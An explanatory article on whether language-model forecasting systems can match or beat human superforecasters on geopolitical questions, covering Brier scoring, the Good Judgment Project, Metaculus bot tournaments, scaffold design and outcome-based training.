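# Can Machine Forecasters Outperform Superforecasters on Geopolitical Questions?

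## Superforecasters, machine forecasters and how forecasts are scored

Geopolitical forecasting is the practice of estimating how likely particular events in world politics are, such as a war, a ceasefire, an election result or the fall of a government. Governments have always done it, mostly in words. Since the 2010s, researchers, companies and online platforms have also made numerical forecasts and scored them for accuracy. The people with the best records are called superforecasters, a label that psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania gave to the top performers in a tournament that a US intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Since 2024 they have had competition from machine forecasters, computer systems that use large language models to put probabilities on future events. Whether the machines can outperform the superforecasters depends on what counts as a forecast, how its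 accuracy is measured, and which humans the machines are compared with.

### Forecasting questions

Errors are hard to spot when a forecast is worded vaguely. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the joint chiefs of staff to assess a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs put the odds of success at roughly 30 percent but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance", which Kennedy allegedly took to mean better odds. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) use this story in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* to argue for stating forecasts as numbers. A forecast must also answer a question whose outcome can later be checked.

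The question "Will a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine be in force on 30 June 2027?" is ambiguous on its own. People could disagree about whether a three-day holiday truce counts, or a deal that covers only strikes on power stations, or a signed agreement that both armies break every night. The question's writer therefore adds resolution criteria. The writer might require that both governments have announced a halt to fighting along the whole front, and that neither has publicly withdrawn from it by noon on that day. The writer might also specify that isolated violations do not matter and that reports from named news agencies will be used to settle the facts. After the date in the question, called the deadline, someone applies the criteria and rules yes or no. This ruling is the question's resolution, and the forecasts can be scored only after it is made.

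Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of this research, uses what he calls the clairvoyance test, which requires that a person who could see the future be able to answer the question without asking what it means. Writing questions that pass is harder than it looks. Mandel (2019) reports in *Too soon to tell ...*, a commentary on one research team's study, that 28 of the 99 forecasting questions the team made from statements in US intelligence reports were too fuzzy.

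### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. A forecaster who gave 70 percent to an event that then happened scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event had not happened, the forecast would have scored 0.49. A forecast of 50 percent, which is what someone who knows nothing about the question would give, scores 0.25 either way. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a forecast of 95 percent for an event that does not happen scores 0.90.

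Forecasters also get their best expected score under this formula by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is *p* but announces *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The second term is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so that is where the expected score is lowest. Someone who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for saying 90 percent. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

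The first term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the lowest expected score any forecaster can achieve. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for a one-in-a-hundred event, so a low average score may mean only that the questions were easy. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, contrasts the question of whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month with whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. Two forecasters' Brier scores are comparable when both answered the same questions at about the same time. Otherwise, comparing them requires a correction for question difficulty, which introduces its own errors.

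Brier scores are reported on two scales that are easy to confuse. Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, counting "yes" and "no" separately. Scores on a yes-or-no question therefore run from 0 to 2, exactly double those of the one-sided version, which run from 0 to 1. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind a running test of machine forecasters, uses the 0–1 version, while the papers on the 2011–2015 tournament mostly use the 0–2 version. In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues give the two-sided formula but mistakenly print the one-sided totals, 0.16 and 0.36, instead of 0.32 and 0.72.

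### Calibration and base rates

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events that they put at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time, the events that they put at 10 percent about 10 percent of the time, and so on. Calibration is a virtue, but a cheap one. Suppose that one in five events of some kind happens. A forecaster who says 20 percent every time has perfect calibration, a Brier score of 0.16, and no ability to tell one case from another. A second forecaster sorts the same events into two equal piles, says 5 percent for one and 35 percent for the other, and turns out to be right about both rates. Both people are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores about 0.14. The extra skill is discrimination. (Statisticians also call it "resolution", a different sense from the ruling on a question.)

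That one-in-five figure is a base rate, or how often events of a certain kind happen. Good forecasters tend to start from the base rate and adjust it. For the ceasefire question, they would first ask how often similar wars at this stage have stopped within about as many months, then consider this week's negotiations.

A question from the first year of the tournament shows both the method and its limits. It opened on 1 September 2011 and asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by 31 December. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that the best forecasters began at roughly 20 percent, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. Lowering them made sense because, at a constant rate, a 20 percent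 chance over four months leaves only about 5 percent for the last month. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman whom the South Korean coast guard had caught fishing illegally stabbed one of its officers to death with a piece of broken glass. The question brings to mind a naval clash, but the stabbing met its criteria.

Trained teams averaged 1.44 on that question, on the 0–2 scale, about what a constant forecast of 15 percent would score. Untrained people working alone did slightly better, at 1.31. Events forecast at 15 percent should still happen about one time in seven, so the better forecaster can score worse on a single question. This result therefore doesn't show that the training hurt. Comparisons between people, or between people and machines, need many questions.

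### Why averaging helps

The average of several forecasts usually beats most of the forecasts that went into it, partly because people make different mistakes and some of these cancel. Under the Brier score, the score of the average forecast exactly equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts. If three people give 50, 70 and 90 percent to an event that happens, their scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.117. Their average forecast, 70 percent, scores 0.09, and the difference of 0.027 is the variance of their forecasts. The more the forecasters disagree, the more a group gains from averaging, and if they all share the same error it gains nothing.

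A plain average also tends to be too close to 50 percent. If several people with different evidence each arrive at 70 percent, their combined evidence probably justifies a higher figure. The tournament's winning team therefore pushed its averages toward 0 or 1, which statisticians call extremizing. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, describes a simple method that includes this step. It drops the oldest 28 percent of forecasts on a question and gives more weight to people who have been accurate and who update often. It then changes the average *p* to *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ), with *a* set to 1.5, so 70 percent becomes 78. Martin tested the method against two families of statistical models on 694,442 forecasts that 9,480 people had made on 303 of the tournament's questions. It beat all the models, although Martin had not tuned it to the data.

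### The tournament and the Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence community, ran the tournament through its Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme. In 2011 the programme asked five university-based teams to assign probabilities to questions chosen by the intelligence community, on topics ranging from oil prices to leadership changes in Zimbabwe, and to update them until each question closed. Each team could recruit, train and combine forecasters as it liked, and the team with the lowest average Brier score would win.

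The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led from the University of Pennsylvania, won in all four years, with thousands of volunteers and over a million forecasts. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), the project's best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent on 86.2 percent of all daily forecasts. They were 60 percent better than the simple average of a control group and 40 percent better than the other teams. In this literature, "percent better" means a Brier score lower by that percentage.

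The project was also an experiment, because the team assigned volunteers at random to different conditions. Some took a training module of about 45 minutes on base rates, averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence. Some worked alone, and others in online teams that shared news and criticised each other's reasoning. After the first year the researchers took the 60 best performers, five from each condition and roughly the top 2 percent, and put them into five elite teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters. The second-year results of Mellers and colleagues, on the 0–2 scale and for questions that stayed open at least a month, show how the groups compared:

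| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as people working alone were in its last week. Training gave a modest but lasting gain in accuracy, and teamwork gave a larger one by the end of a question. The superforecasters' advantage came in large part from discrimination, though they were also better calibrated. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question on average, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams and 1.4 for people working alone. Frequent updating was the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy in the project. Neglecting to update hurt accuracy.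 When ordinary volunteers declared an outcome certain in the first fifth of a question's life, they were right only about 70 percent of the time.

Many experts whom the team consulted had expected the first year's top forecasters to fall back toward the average, as they would if they had just been lucky. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that as a group they did not, two years in a row. Individuals were less stable, with roughly 70 percent keeping their status from one year to the next, according to Kokotajlo (2019) in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The superforecasters' fine distinctions between probabilities also carried information, since rounding to the nearest ten percentage points made the forecasts measurably less accurate.

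It is harder to say how much of the superforecasters' performance came from talent. They got a flattering title, able teammates and better discussions all at once, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet separated these effects. Superforecasters also account for only part of the project's success in the tournament, much of which came from combining forecasts mathematically. By the same paper's estimates, better recruitment, training and collaborative settings each contributed about 10 percent, while the extremizing algorithm added a further 35 percent over unweighted averaging.

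The method has limits that matter for geopolitics. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, acknowledges in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* that the forecasts add little where many public probabilities already exist, as with oil prices. They also add little when public information is scarce, as when leaders base decisions on classified data.

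### The 30 percent claim

Popular accounts often say that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had access to secrets by about 30 percent. The figure began circulating with *More Chatter Than Needed*, David Ignatius's Washington Post column of 1 November 2013. Ignatius attributed it to an unnamed participant in the project and compared the "top forecasters" with the average analyst who could read intercepted messages. By the following spring, The Washington Times (2014) was repeating it, citing National Public Radio. In a 2015 talk that Kokotajlo quotes, Tetlock instead said that the Good Judgment Project as a whole had outperformed a prediction market inside the intelligence community by 25 or 30 percent. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) cites that talk for the same margin.

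In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. The intelligence community's version ran on a classified network and used points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that it drew an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

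The data behind the comparison come from a study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. It covered 139 questions that ran both in the tournament and on the classified market between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The project's best combined forecast had an average Brier score of 0.15, 34.7 percent lower than the market's 0.23. But that forecast pooled regular volunteers with superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two of Good Judgment's own executives, have since written that the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They also note that fewer than 20 percent of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the column must have rested on something else, which nobody has identified.

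The methods differed too. The volunteers in the winning forecast stated probabilities, which an algorithm weighted and extremized, whereas the analysts traded in a market with few participants. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the consultancy Arb Research, points out that when the project put its own volunteers into a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts in theirs. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. The review's conclusion that part of the gap comes from the algorithm looks right. Goldstein's team also chose the winning algorithm after seeing the results, though this matters less because several alternatives came within 2 percent of it.

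The market also differed from analysts' ordinary work. Mandel observes that its traders volunteered and chose their own questions, while an analyst writing a report usually gets the topic from someone else and faces a deadline. On a separate set of questions, five analysts who forecast without a market scored 0.194 against the market's 0.188, a difference well within chance. The evidence supports only a narrower version of the famous claim, that for one year a well-combined poll of volunteers without access to secrets had a Brier score about a third lower than a classified market's. That is an impressive result for pooling, but it does not compare superforecasters with intelligence analysts.

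### Which humans?

The same vagueness returns when people compare machines with "humans", a word that can mean at least six things.

The weakest commonly used baseline is the general public, people with little or no forecasting experience who answer a survey. The median of all their responses tends to be a stronger baseline than a typical respondent because it already has some of the benefit of averaging. Crowd forecasts from platforms such as Metaculus or Good Judgment Open are usually stronger than the public's. People choose to take part and can revise their forecasts as news arrives, and the site combines the results. A market price comes from traders who risk money or points, and it reflects the balance between optimistic and pessimistic traders rather than a vote. Its quality depends on how many people trade and how much they have at stake, as the thin classified market suggests.

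A single expert is often a poor baseline. For research published in 2005, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists, who were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. He had promised them anonymity and held no open competition, so the study may understate what experts can do when they try. There is little evidence on whether skilled generalists beat experts. The Arb review found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and in that unpublished work the forecasters led by about 3 percent.

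The top two groups of proven forecasters are Metaculus Pros and superforecasters. Metaculus hires Pros for their record on its platform, and they answer the same questions as the machines in its contests. Superforecasters earned their name in the Good Judgment Project or through its successor company. The two groups are comparable in standing but were selected differently, so results against one do not automatically carry over to the other.

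How a group works matters as much as who is in it. In the tournament, the superforecasters talked to each other and kept revising their forecasts, two habits that were associated with their success. A median of superforecasters who each answer once, mostly alone, leaves out both habits. This is a central complaint in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a 2026 reply to claims that machines have caught up with the superforecasters ForecastBench surveyed in 2024.

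### What it means for a machine to win

A machine forecaster takes a question and returns a probability. It usually consists of one or more language models with access to search and other tools. A program around the models, called the scaffold, runs the searches, prompts the models, repeats the forecast and averages the answers. A machine forecaster that competes in a tournament is called a bot. The Brier score is calculated for its forecasts in the same way as for anyone else's.

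Reports on machine forecasters often conflate claims that need very different evidence. A machine that beats a survey of the public is better than the average person, but it may still be well below the best forecasters. On ForecastBench's accuracy index, always guessing 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford gives scores of 62.8 for ordinary people and 68.9 for superforecasters. The best specialised AI systems scored 68.8 in the autumn of 2026.

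In practice, a claim that a machine has reached parity with top human forecasters means that a test showed no statistically significant difference between them. This result is easy to get with a small test. Suppose the difference between a machine's and a superforecaster's Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, and the superforecaster is truly better by 0.01 on average. If the questions are independent, it would take more than 850 of them for a gap of that size to be significant at the usual 95 percent level. With 100 questions, the test would probably show no significant difference.

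A machine can be considered better than top human forecasters only if it beats superforecasters or Metaculus Pros by more than luck would explain. Both must forecast the same questions at the same moment with the same information, and the humans must be able to discuss and update their forecasts as they normally would.

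## How a machine forecaster works

A language model that answers from memory is a weak forecaster. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms and markets, without showing them any news. Each question had opened after the models' knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing, so no model could have memorised the answer. The best model, a version of GPT-4, had an average Brier score of 0.208. Most scored about the same as or worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent, which scores 0.25. Crowd forecasts on the same questions scored 0.149.

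The team then built a scaffold that found recent news, prompted the models to reason about it and combined several forecasts, which brought the score to 0.179. Later systems use much stronger models, but many still research first and then predict. For example, in mid-January 2027 a bot might receive the earlier question of whether a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine will be in force on 30 June 2027, with the same resolution criteria.

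### Finding the evidence

The bot starts from the question's title, background, resolution criteria and dates. Searching for the title alone would mostly turn up reports about peace talks, so Halawi and colleagues also prompted a model to split each question into sub-questions and write a search query for each. For an election, the title search finds polls, and the sub-questions lead to campaign finances, economic indicators and events abroad. For the ceasefire, they might cover each government's demands, the movement of the front, each army's supply of men and ammunition, and what happened to earlier truces. This step fails when the queries miss something relevant. For example, if none covers the chance that one side will renounce a deal after signing it, the later steps get no evidence about that.

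News services return articles for each query, many of them irrelevant. The researchers had a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, rate each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the scaffold discarded articles with low ratings. GPT-3.5 then summarised the rest, and the 15 most relevant summaries went into the forecasting prompt. Ordering the summaries by relevance gave better forecasts than ordering them by date.

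The researchers ran a backtest, which uses questions that have already resolved, so the scaffold also had to exclude every article published after the simulated date of the forecast. A live bot doesn't need this cutoff, but it can still mistake old news for new. If a summary omits the date, a report from the previous spring that talks have collapsed, or that a three-day holiday truce has begun, looks like this week's news. Metaculus published advice from 37 bot makers after its spring 2026 tournament, and one wrote that many of their bot's mistakes came from lacking the latest value of some figure.

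News retrieval supplied about three quarters of the 2024 system's gain over the best model used alone. The full system, which included a copy of GPT-4 that the team had trained further on good forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.179. Removing that copy worsened the score to 0.186, and removing the news as well worsened it to 0.206. That was almost the score of the best model used alone, so the carefully chosen prompt added very little.

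In many newer systems, the model runs its own searches and reads the first results before deciding what to look for next. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, finds a close link between the quality of the search and the quality of the forecast. Many of the bot makers who gave advice to Metaculus rank research above prompting. An agent that runs dozens of searches and reads dozens of pages costs about a dollar per forecast with a frontier model (one of the most capable available), according to *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents.

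### From evidence to a probability

The model now receives the question and the evidence and writes out its reasoning before giving a number. Halawi and colleagues prompted it to restate the question, give reasons why the event might or might not happen, weigh them by importance and make a first forecast. They then had it check that forecast for overconfidence and underconfidence against historical base rates. Weighing the reasons matters because a language model can argue for almost anything, and some of its arguments may be weak.

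Metaculus runs simple bots as a baseline in its tournaments, using a prompt of about 30 lines. In the prompt, the model is a forecaster interviewing for a job, and it must write notes on the time left, the outcome if nothing changed, a scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that "the world changes slowly most of the time". For the ceasefire, the notes would record that five and a half months remain and that the fighting continues if nothing changes, so the answer would be No. In the No scenario, talks drag on past June. In the Yes scenario, both governments announce a halt in the spring and stick to it.

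To get a base rate, the bot needs a set of comparable cases. Suppose it finds 50 half-year periods in past wars between states, and 4 of them ended with a general ceasefire in force, for a base rate of 8 percent. The rate depends on what the bot counts. Including truces of a few days would raise it, and using only wars that had already lasted for years might leave too few cases for a reliable rate. One of the bot makers in the Metaculus collection inserted a base rate before the model saw any news, capped how far the news could move the forecast, and called this the biggest single improvement to the bot.

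Some systems divide the reasoning among several models. FutureSearch's tool for scanning the prediction market Kalshi assigns six research agents to each question. They cover the current state of affairs, base rates, key factors, expert opinion, the case for Yes and the case for No. The tool then makes three forecasts from this research and takes their median. The process costs about $0.60 per question.

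A model can misread a question's criteria and so reason well about the wrong event. On the ceasefire question, it might count a deal that covers only strikes on power stations, although the criteria require a halt along the whole front. One bot maker told Metaculus that all of the bot's supposedly independent forecasts had rested on the same silly assumption about the criteria. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the forecasts share.

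A related error is to mistake an open question for a resolved one. Searching in January, the bot finds an announcement that the two sides have agreed on a truce, concludes that the matter is over and answers 99 percent. Metaculus (2026), which synthesized 11 of its own analyses, reports that bot makers repeatedly mention this failure and recommends an explicit guard against it. Its standard prompt includes a line stating that the criteria have not yet been met. The opposite mistake is just as damaging. Questions about whether something will happen before a given date imply that it has not happened yet, and one maker lost 90 points by leaving that assumption out of the bot's instructions.

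Those points are peer scores, which Metaculus uses to rank bots. A bot's peer score on a question is 100 × ln(p/g), where p is the probability the bot gave to what happened and g is the geometric mean of the probabilities its rivals gave to it. Suppose the rivals give the ceasefire 8 percent and the careless bot gives it 99 percent. If the war is still under way on 30 June, the bot gave 1 percent to what happened and its rivals gave 92 percent, so it scores 100 × ln(0.01/0.92), or about −452. The ten best bots of spring 2026 averaged between 13 and 19 points per question, so one such error would cancel their average gains from 24 to 34 questions.

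### Combining and correcting forecasts

A language model often gives different probabilities when run twice on the same prompt, so most systems run it several times. Halawi and colleagues collected six forecasts, three from GPT-4 with different prompts and three from their further-trained copy. They combined these with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of the most extreme answers. Suppose six runs on the ceasefire give 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 30 percent, and the 30 comes from a run that counted partial truces. The plain average is 11 percent. Averaging without the highest and lowest answers gives 8 percent, which is also the median.

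Combining forecasts helps more when they differ, for models as for people. The forecasting company Mantic compared models in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 made such similar predictions that combining them added little. Grok 4 disagreed with the others more often while still scoring well, and removing it from the best combination worsened the predictions more than removing any other model did.

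The last step corrects habitual errors. A system's record on resolved questions may show, for example, that the events it puts at 90 percent happen only 80 percent of the time. Platt scaling is a common remedy. It converts the probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), stretches or shrinks them by a factor *a*, shifts them by a constant *b*, and converts the result back:

*p*′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* · ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b*))

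The system's builder chooses the *a* and *b* that would have given the best scores on past questions. An *a* below 1 pulls forecasts toward 50 percent, and an *a* above 1 pushes them away from it. A negative *b* lowers every forecast. Suppose a bot has been overconfident and has overestimated the chance of Yes, and the fit gives *a* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.3. A forecast of 70 percent has log-odds of 0.847, which become 0.8 × 0.847 − 0.3 = 0.378, or 59 percent. The ceasefire forecast rises from 8 percent to 9.5 percent. The same formula, with *b* at zero and *a* above 1, extremizes the average forecast of a human crowd.

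When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025, the forecasts' Brier scores improved by 0.016 on binary questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. The 2024 system trailed the crowd by 0.03, about twice the binary gain, though the two figures come from different questions.

The 2024 system built by Halawi and colleagues was already well calibrated, and standard corrections did not improve it. It was still underconfident and rarely gave very low probabilities. Where the crowd was nearly certain, the system was on the right side of 50 percent more often than the crowd, yet its Brier score was 0.04 worse. The researchers suspected that safety training had taught the models to hedge. Hedging worsens scores on geopolitical questions because the answer to many of them is almost certainly No. On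 security and defence questions, the system's Brier score was 0.174 against the crowd's 0.129, a wider gap than across all questions, although the researchers warn that the samples for single topics were small.

A correction can also become outdated, because it fits the errors of one model and the next model may err in the other direction. Several makers in the Metaculus collection tried extremizing and dropped it, and one blamed a poor season on switching mid-tournament to a newer model that turned out to be overconfident.

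### Systems of 2026

Cassi, a company that has done well on the ForecastBench test, outlined its system for *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026). The system writes sub-questions and search queries, collects current material through the search service Tavily, and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models (o3 and GPT-5 in the version described) then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and gives the final probability. Cassi does not correct the result with Platt scaling or similar methods because it finds current models already broadly well calibrated.

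On questions taken from prediction platforms, Cassi's system also compares its forecast with the market price. If the two are far apart, a model reviews the forecast and may change it. The version with this step scored nearly 0.01 Brier points better than the version without it, so part of the system's accuracy on those questions comes from the market price. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the design was still much the same in July, but Cassi had improved how the system gathers, organises and synthesises information.

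xAI did far less. Its team gave a preview of the Grok 4.20 model the question and access to web search, search of posts on X and a tool for running code. It then collected eight forecasts and averaged them. When Bastani and colleagues wrote, this system and Cassi's had the same rank on ForecastBench. The tie is a caution against crediting elaborate pipelines too quickly, but it cannot settle how much they help, since the two systems ran on different models.

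GreeneiBot2 won the Metaculus bot tournament in spring 2026, ahead of 172 others. Its code is not public, but its maker has described how it works. The bot runs several research processes at once. It takes news and longer research reports from AskNews, uses two Perplexity models for search and deep research, and searches the web with GPT-5. Another component opens the web pages that the resolution criteria link to, takes screenshots, and passes them to GPT-5 or a browser-control tool. For a question about petrol prices, the bot can therefore read the current figure on the page that will settle the question, which lets it avoid stale data and check the criteria. GreeneiBot2 makes several forecasting runs, checks the results against the platform's rules and combines them. Metaculus relays this description but does not suggest which parts explain the win.

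### What separates good bots from bad ones

The main evidence on what makes a bot forecast well comes from Metaculus, which surveyed bot makers about how their systems worked and compared the answers with tournament scores. In the first four tournaments, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the choice of model mattered most. Simple bots running a frontier model placed in the top five, and no prompt could make a weaker model perform as well. By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 makers who answered the survey were using frontier models, and other differences between bots began to show in their scores.

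The autumn winners made about 28 model calls per question, usually spread over research, forecasting, criticism and combining the results, while the other makers made about 7. Winners used 1.75 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. No single search provider was consistently best. These comparisons cover only 29 prize winners and 10 other makers, and they are only correlations. A maker who pays for 28 calls may also check the code more carefully or buy better search, and the survey cannot separate the effects of these habits.

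Metaculus also estimated that a good scaffold improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. The five best bots with elaborate scaffolds beat a simple baseline by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question, which means they put roughly 5 to 12 percent more probability on what happened. Frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the bots' lead equaled about five and a half to twelve months of progress, with a midpoint of about nine.

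The estimate is probably too high, because the five best of the 134 bots in that tournament owed part of their lead to luck. The comparison also does not measure the benefit of a scaffold over no scaffold, since the baseline bots already search the web, run a prompt and combine five forecasts.

In spring 2026 Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots against their scores and corrected for the number of tests. With 33 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, one or two should look significant by luck alone. Four did, and none survived the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported as significant. The strongest correlation was with the use of GPT-5.4 for the final forecast, at 0.42. Several of the autumn findings shrank or vanished:

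| Feature | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | correlation 0.42 | correlation 0.19 |
| Model calls per question | 28 for winners, 7 for others | correlation 0.20 |
| Explicit base rates | 0.38, among winners | 0.02 |
| Capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum | 0.48, among winners | −0.03 |
| Hours of development | 0.08 | 0.32 |

None of the spring figures in the table is significant after correction. This does not refute the autumn survey, because the spring correlations used only 42 bots, and a sample that small would miss many real effects. The spring survey also overrepresented winners, who had to answer it to collect their prizes. They made up 62 percent of the respondents analysed, against 28 percent of all participating makers. The results for research sources and model calls point the same way in both seasons. The base-rate and capping results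 do not, so a builder should put little weight on them.

In a controlled comparison in spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. The bot that reasoned more did better in all eight pairs. For GPT-5.1, the extra reasoning raised the average peer score from 4.6 to 11.3. If extra reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of eight wins would be 1 in 256, but the pairs were not fully independent because they all answered the same questions.

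The baseline bots have fallen behind. The best of them placed 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Newer models probably explain part of the spring gap, though Metaculus credits better scaffolds. The best baseline ran GPT-5.1 all season, while nine of the ten highest-placed bot makers in the survey used GPT-5.4. Charts of plain models can still understate what machines can do. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this point about Metaculus's public chart, which leaves out specialised scaffolds.

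FutureSearch tried to isolate the scaffold's effect by running the same models with the same prompts on 1,907 resolved questions, both in its own research scaffold and in the agent software that the models' makers supply. GPT-5.5 did better in its maker's software, by 0.009 on a score that combines Brier scores with a similar measure for numeric questions, at about four times the cost. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change at high reasoning effort. At maximum effort it did 0.007 worse in its maker's software, mostly because of larger misses on questions 60 days ahead. FutureSearch designed both the benchmark and one of the scaffolds, but the paired design gives much stronger evidence than a survey would. The results also show that a scaffold's value depends on the model using it.

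Reliability also matters. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source entry in autumn 2025, lost 80 points on one question because of a units error and about 150 by missing ten questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval* mentions another maker who lost roughly $500 in prize money to one bug on a rare question format. Complexity makes such errors more likely. One entrant in the Metaculus collection placed 20th in autumn with a simple bot, then added extremizing, crowd blending and a rule against forecasting without enough research, and fell to about 63rd in spring. Another cut its system from 13 specialised model roles to two models after finding that the roles added little accuracy for their cost.

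### Training on outcomes

All of these systems can run on general-purpose models, but a builder can also train a model to forecast. Halawi and colleagues trained GPT-4 to imitate successful forecasts. They generated 73,632 pieces of reasoning, each with a forecast, and kept the 13,253 whose forecasts scored better than the crowd's and were within 15 percentage points of it. The limit was meant to prevent overconfidence, since some forecasts far from the crowd's beat it by luck. They then trained the model on the 6,000 most recent examples.

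More recent projects use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and the training program rewards the better ones. Questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff suit this method because the trainers know the outcomes and the model does not. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question that resolved Yes and gives 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. If the reward is one minus the Brier score, the attempts receive 0.36, 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96, with a mean of 0.70. The program then adjusts the model so that reasoning like that behind the two forecasts with above-average rewards becomes more likely and reasoning like that behind the other two becomes less likely. On a single question this rewards luck along with judgement, but over thousands of questions the model gets the most reward by reporting its actual probability estimates, because the Brier score is strictly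 proper.

Benjamin Turtel and colleagues were early users of this approach, training models on yes-or-no questions with the Brier score as the reward. Metaculus judges that such work has brought small models close to the previous generation of commercial models, but not to the level of the best models of the time. It adds that some of the papers rely on private backtests, so their models' performance on live questions is unknown.

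Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that yes-or-no questions give a noisy training signal, because bad reasoning reaches the right answer about half the time. They turned about 248,000 news articles into about 52,000 short-answer questions, such as who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. One model wrote the questions, and another removed bad ones and rewrote those that gave away the answer. More than 40 percent of the selected questions had contained the answer, and training on uncleaned questions made the model worse.

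OpenForecaster gives an answer and a probability *q* that it is right. The score is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. The expected score is highest when *q* matches the model's true confidence, but guessing on hard questions earns little. A model whose best guess has a 5 percent chance of being right can expect a score of only 0.05², or 0.0025, compared with zero for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. Models trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 percent of the time. The researchers added a bonus of 1 for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.0525. Since the bonus does not depend on *q*, the model still does best by stating its true confidence. With the bonus, "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent.

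OpenForecaster started as Qwen3-8B, a small model with freely available weights. Chandak and colleagues backtested it on 302 questions from May to August 2025 that they had set aside until the end, and gave it news only up to a month before each question resolved. After training, it had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model 15 times its size, though several larger models named the right answer more often. The same training raised the accuracy of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 25 percentage points.

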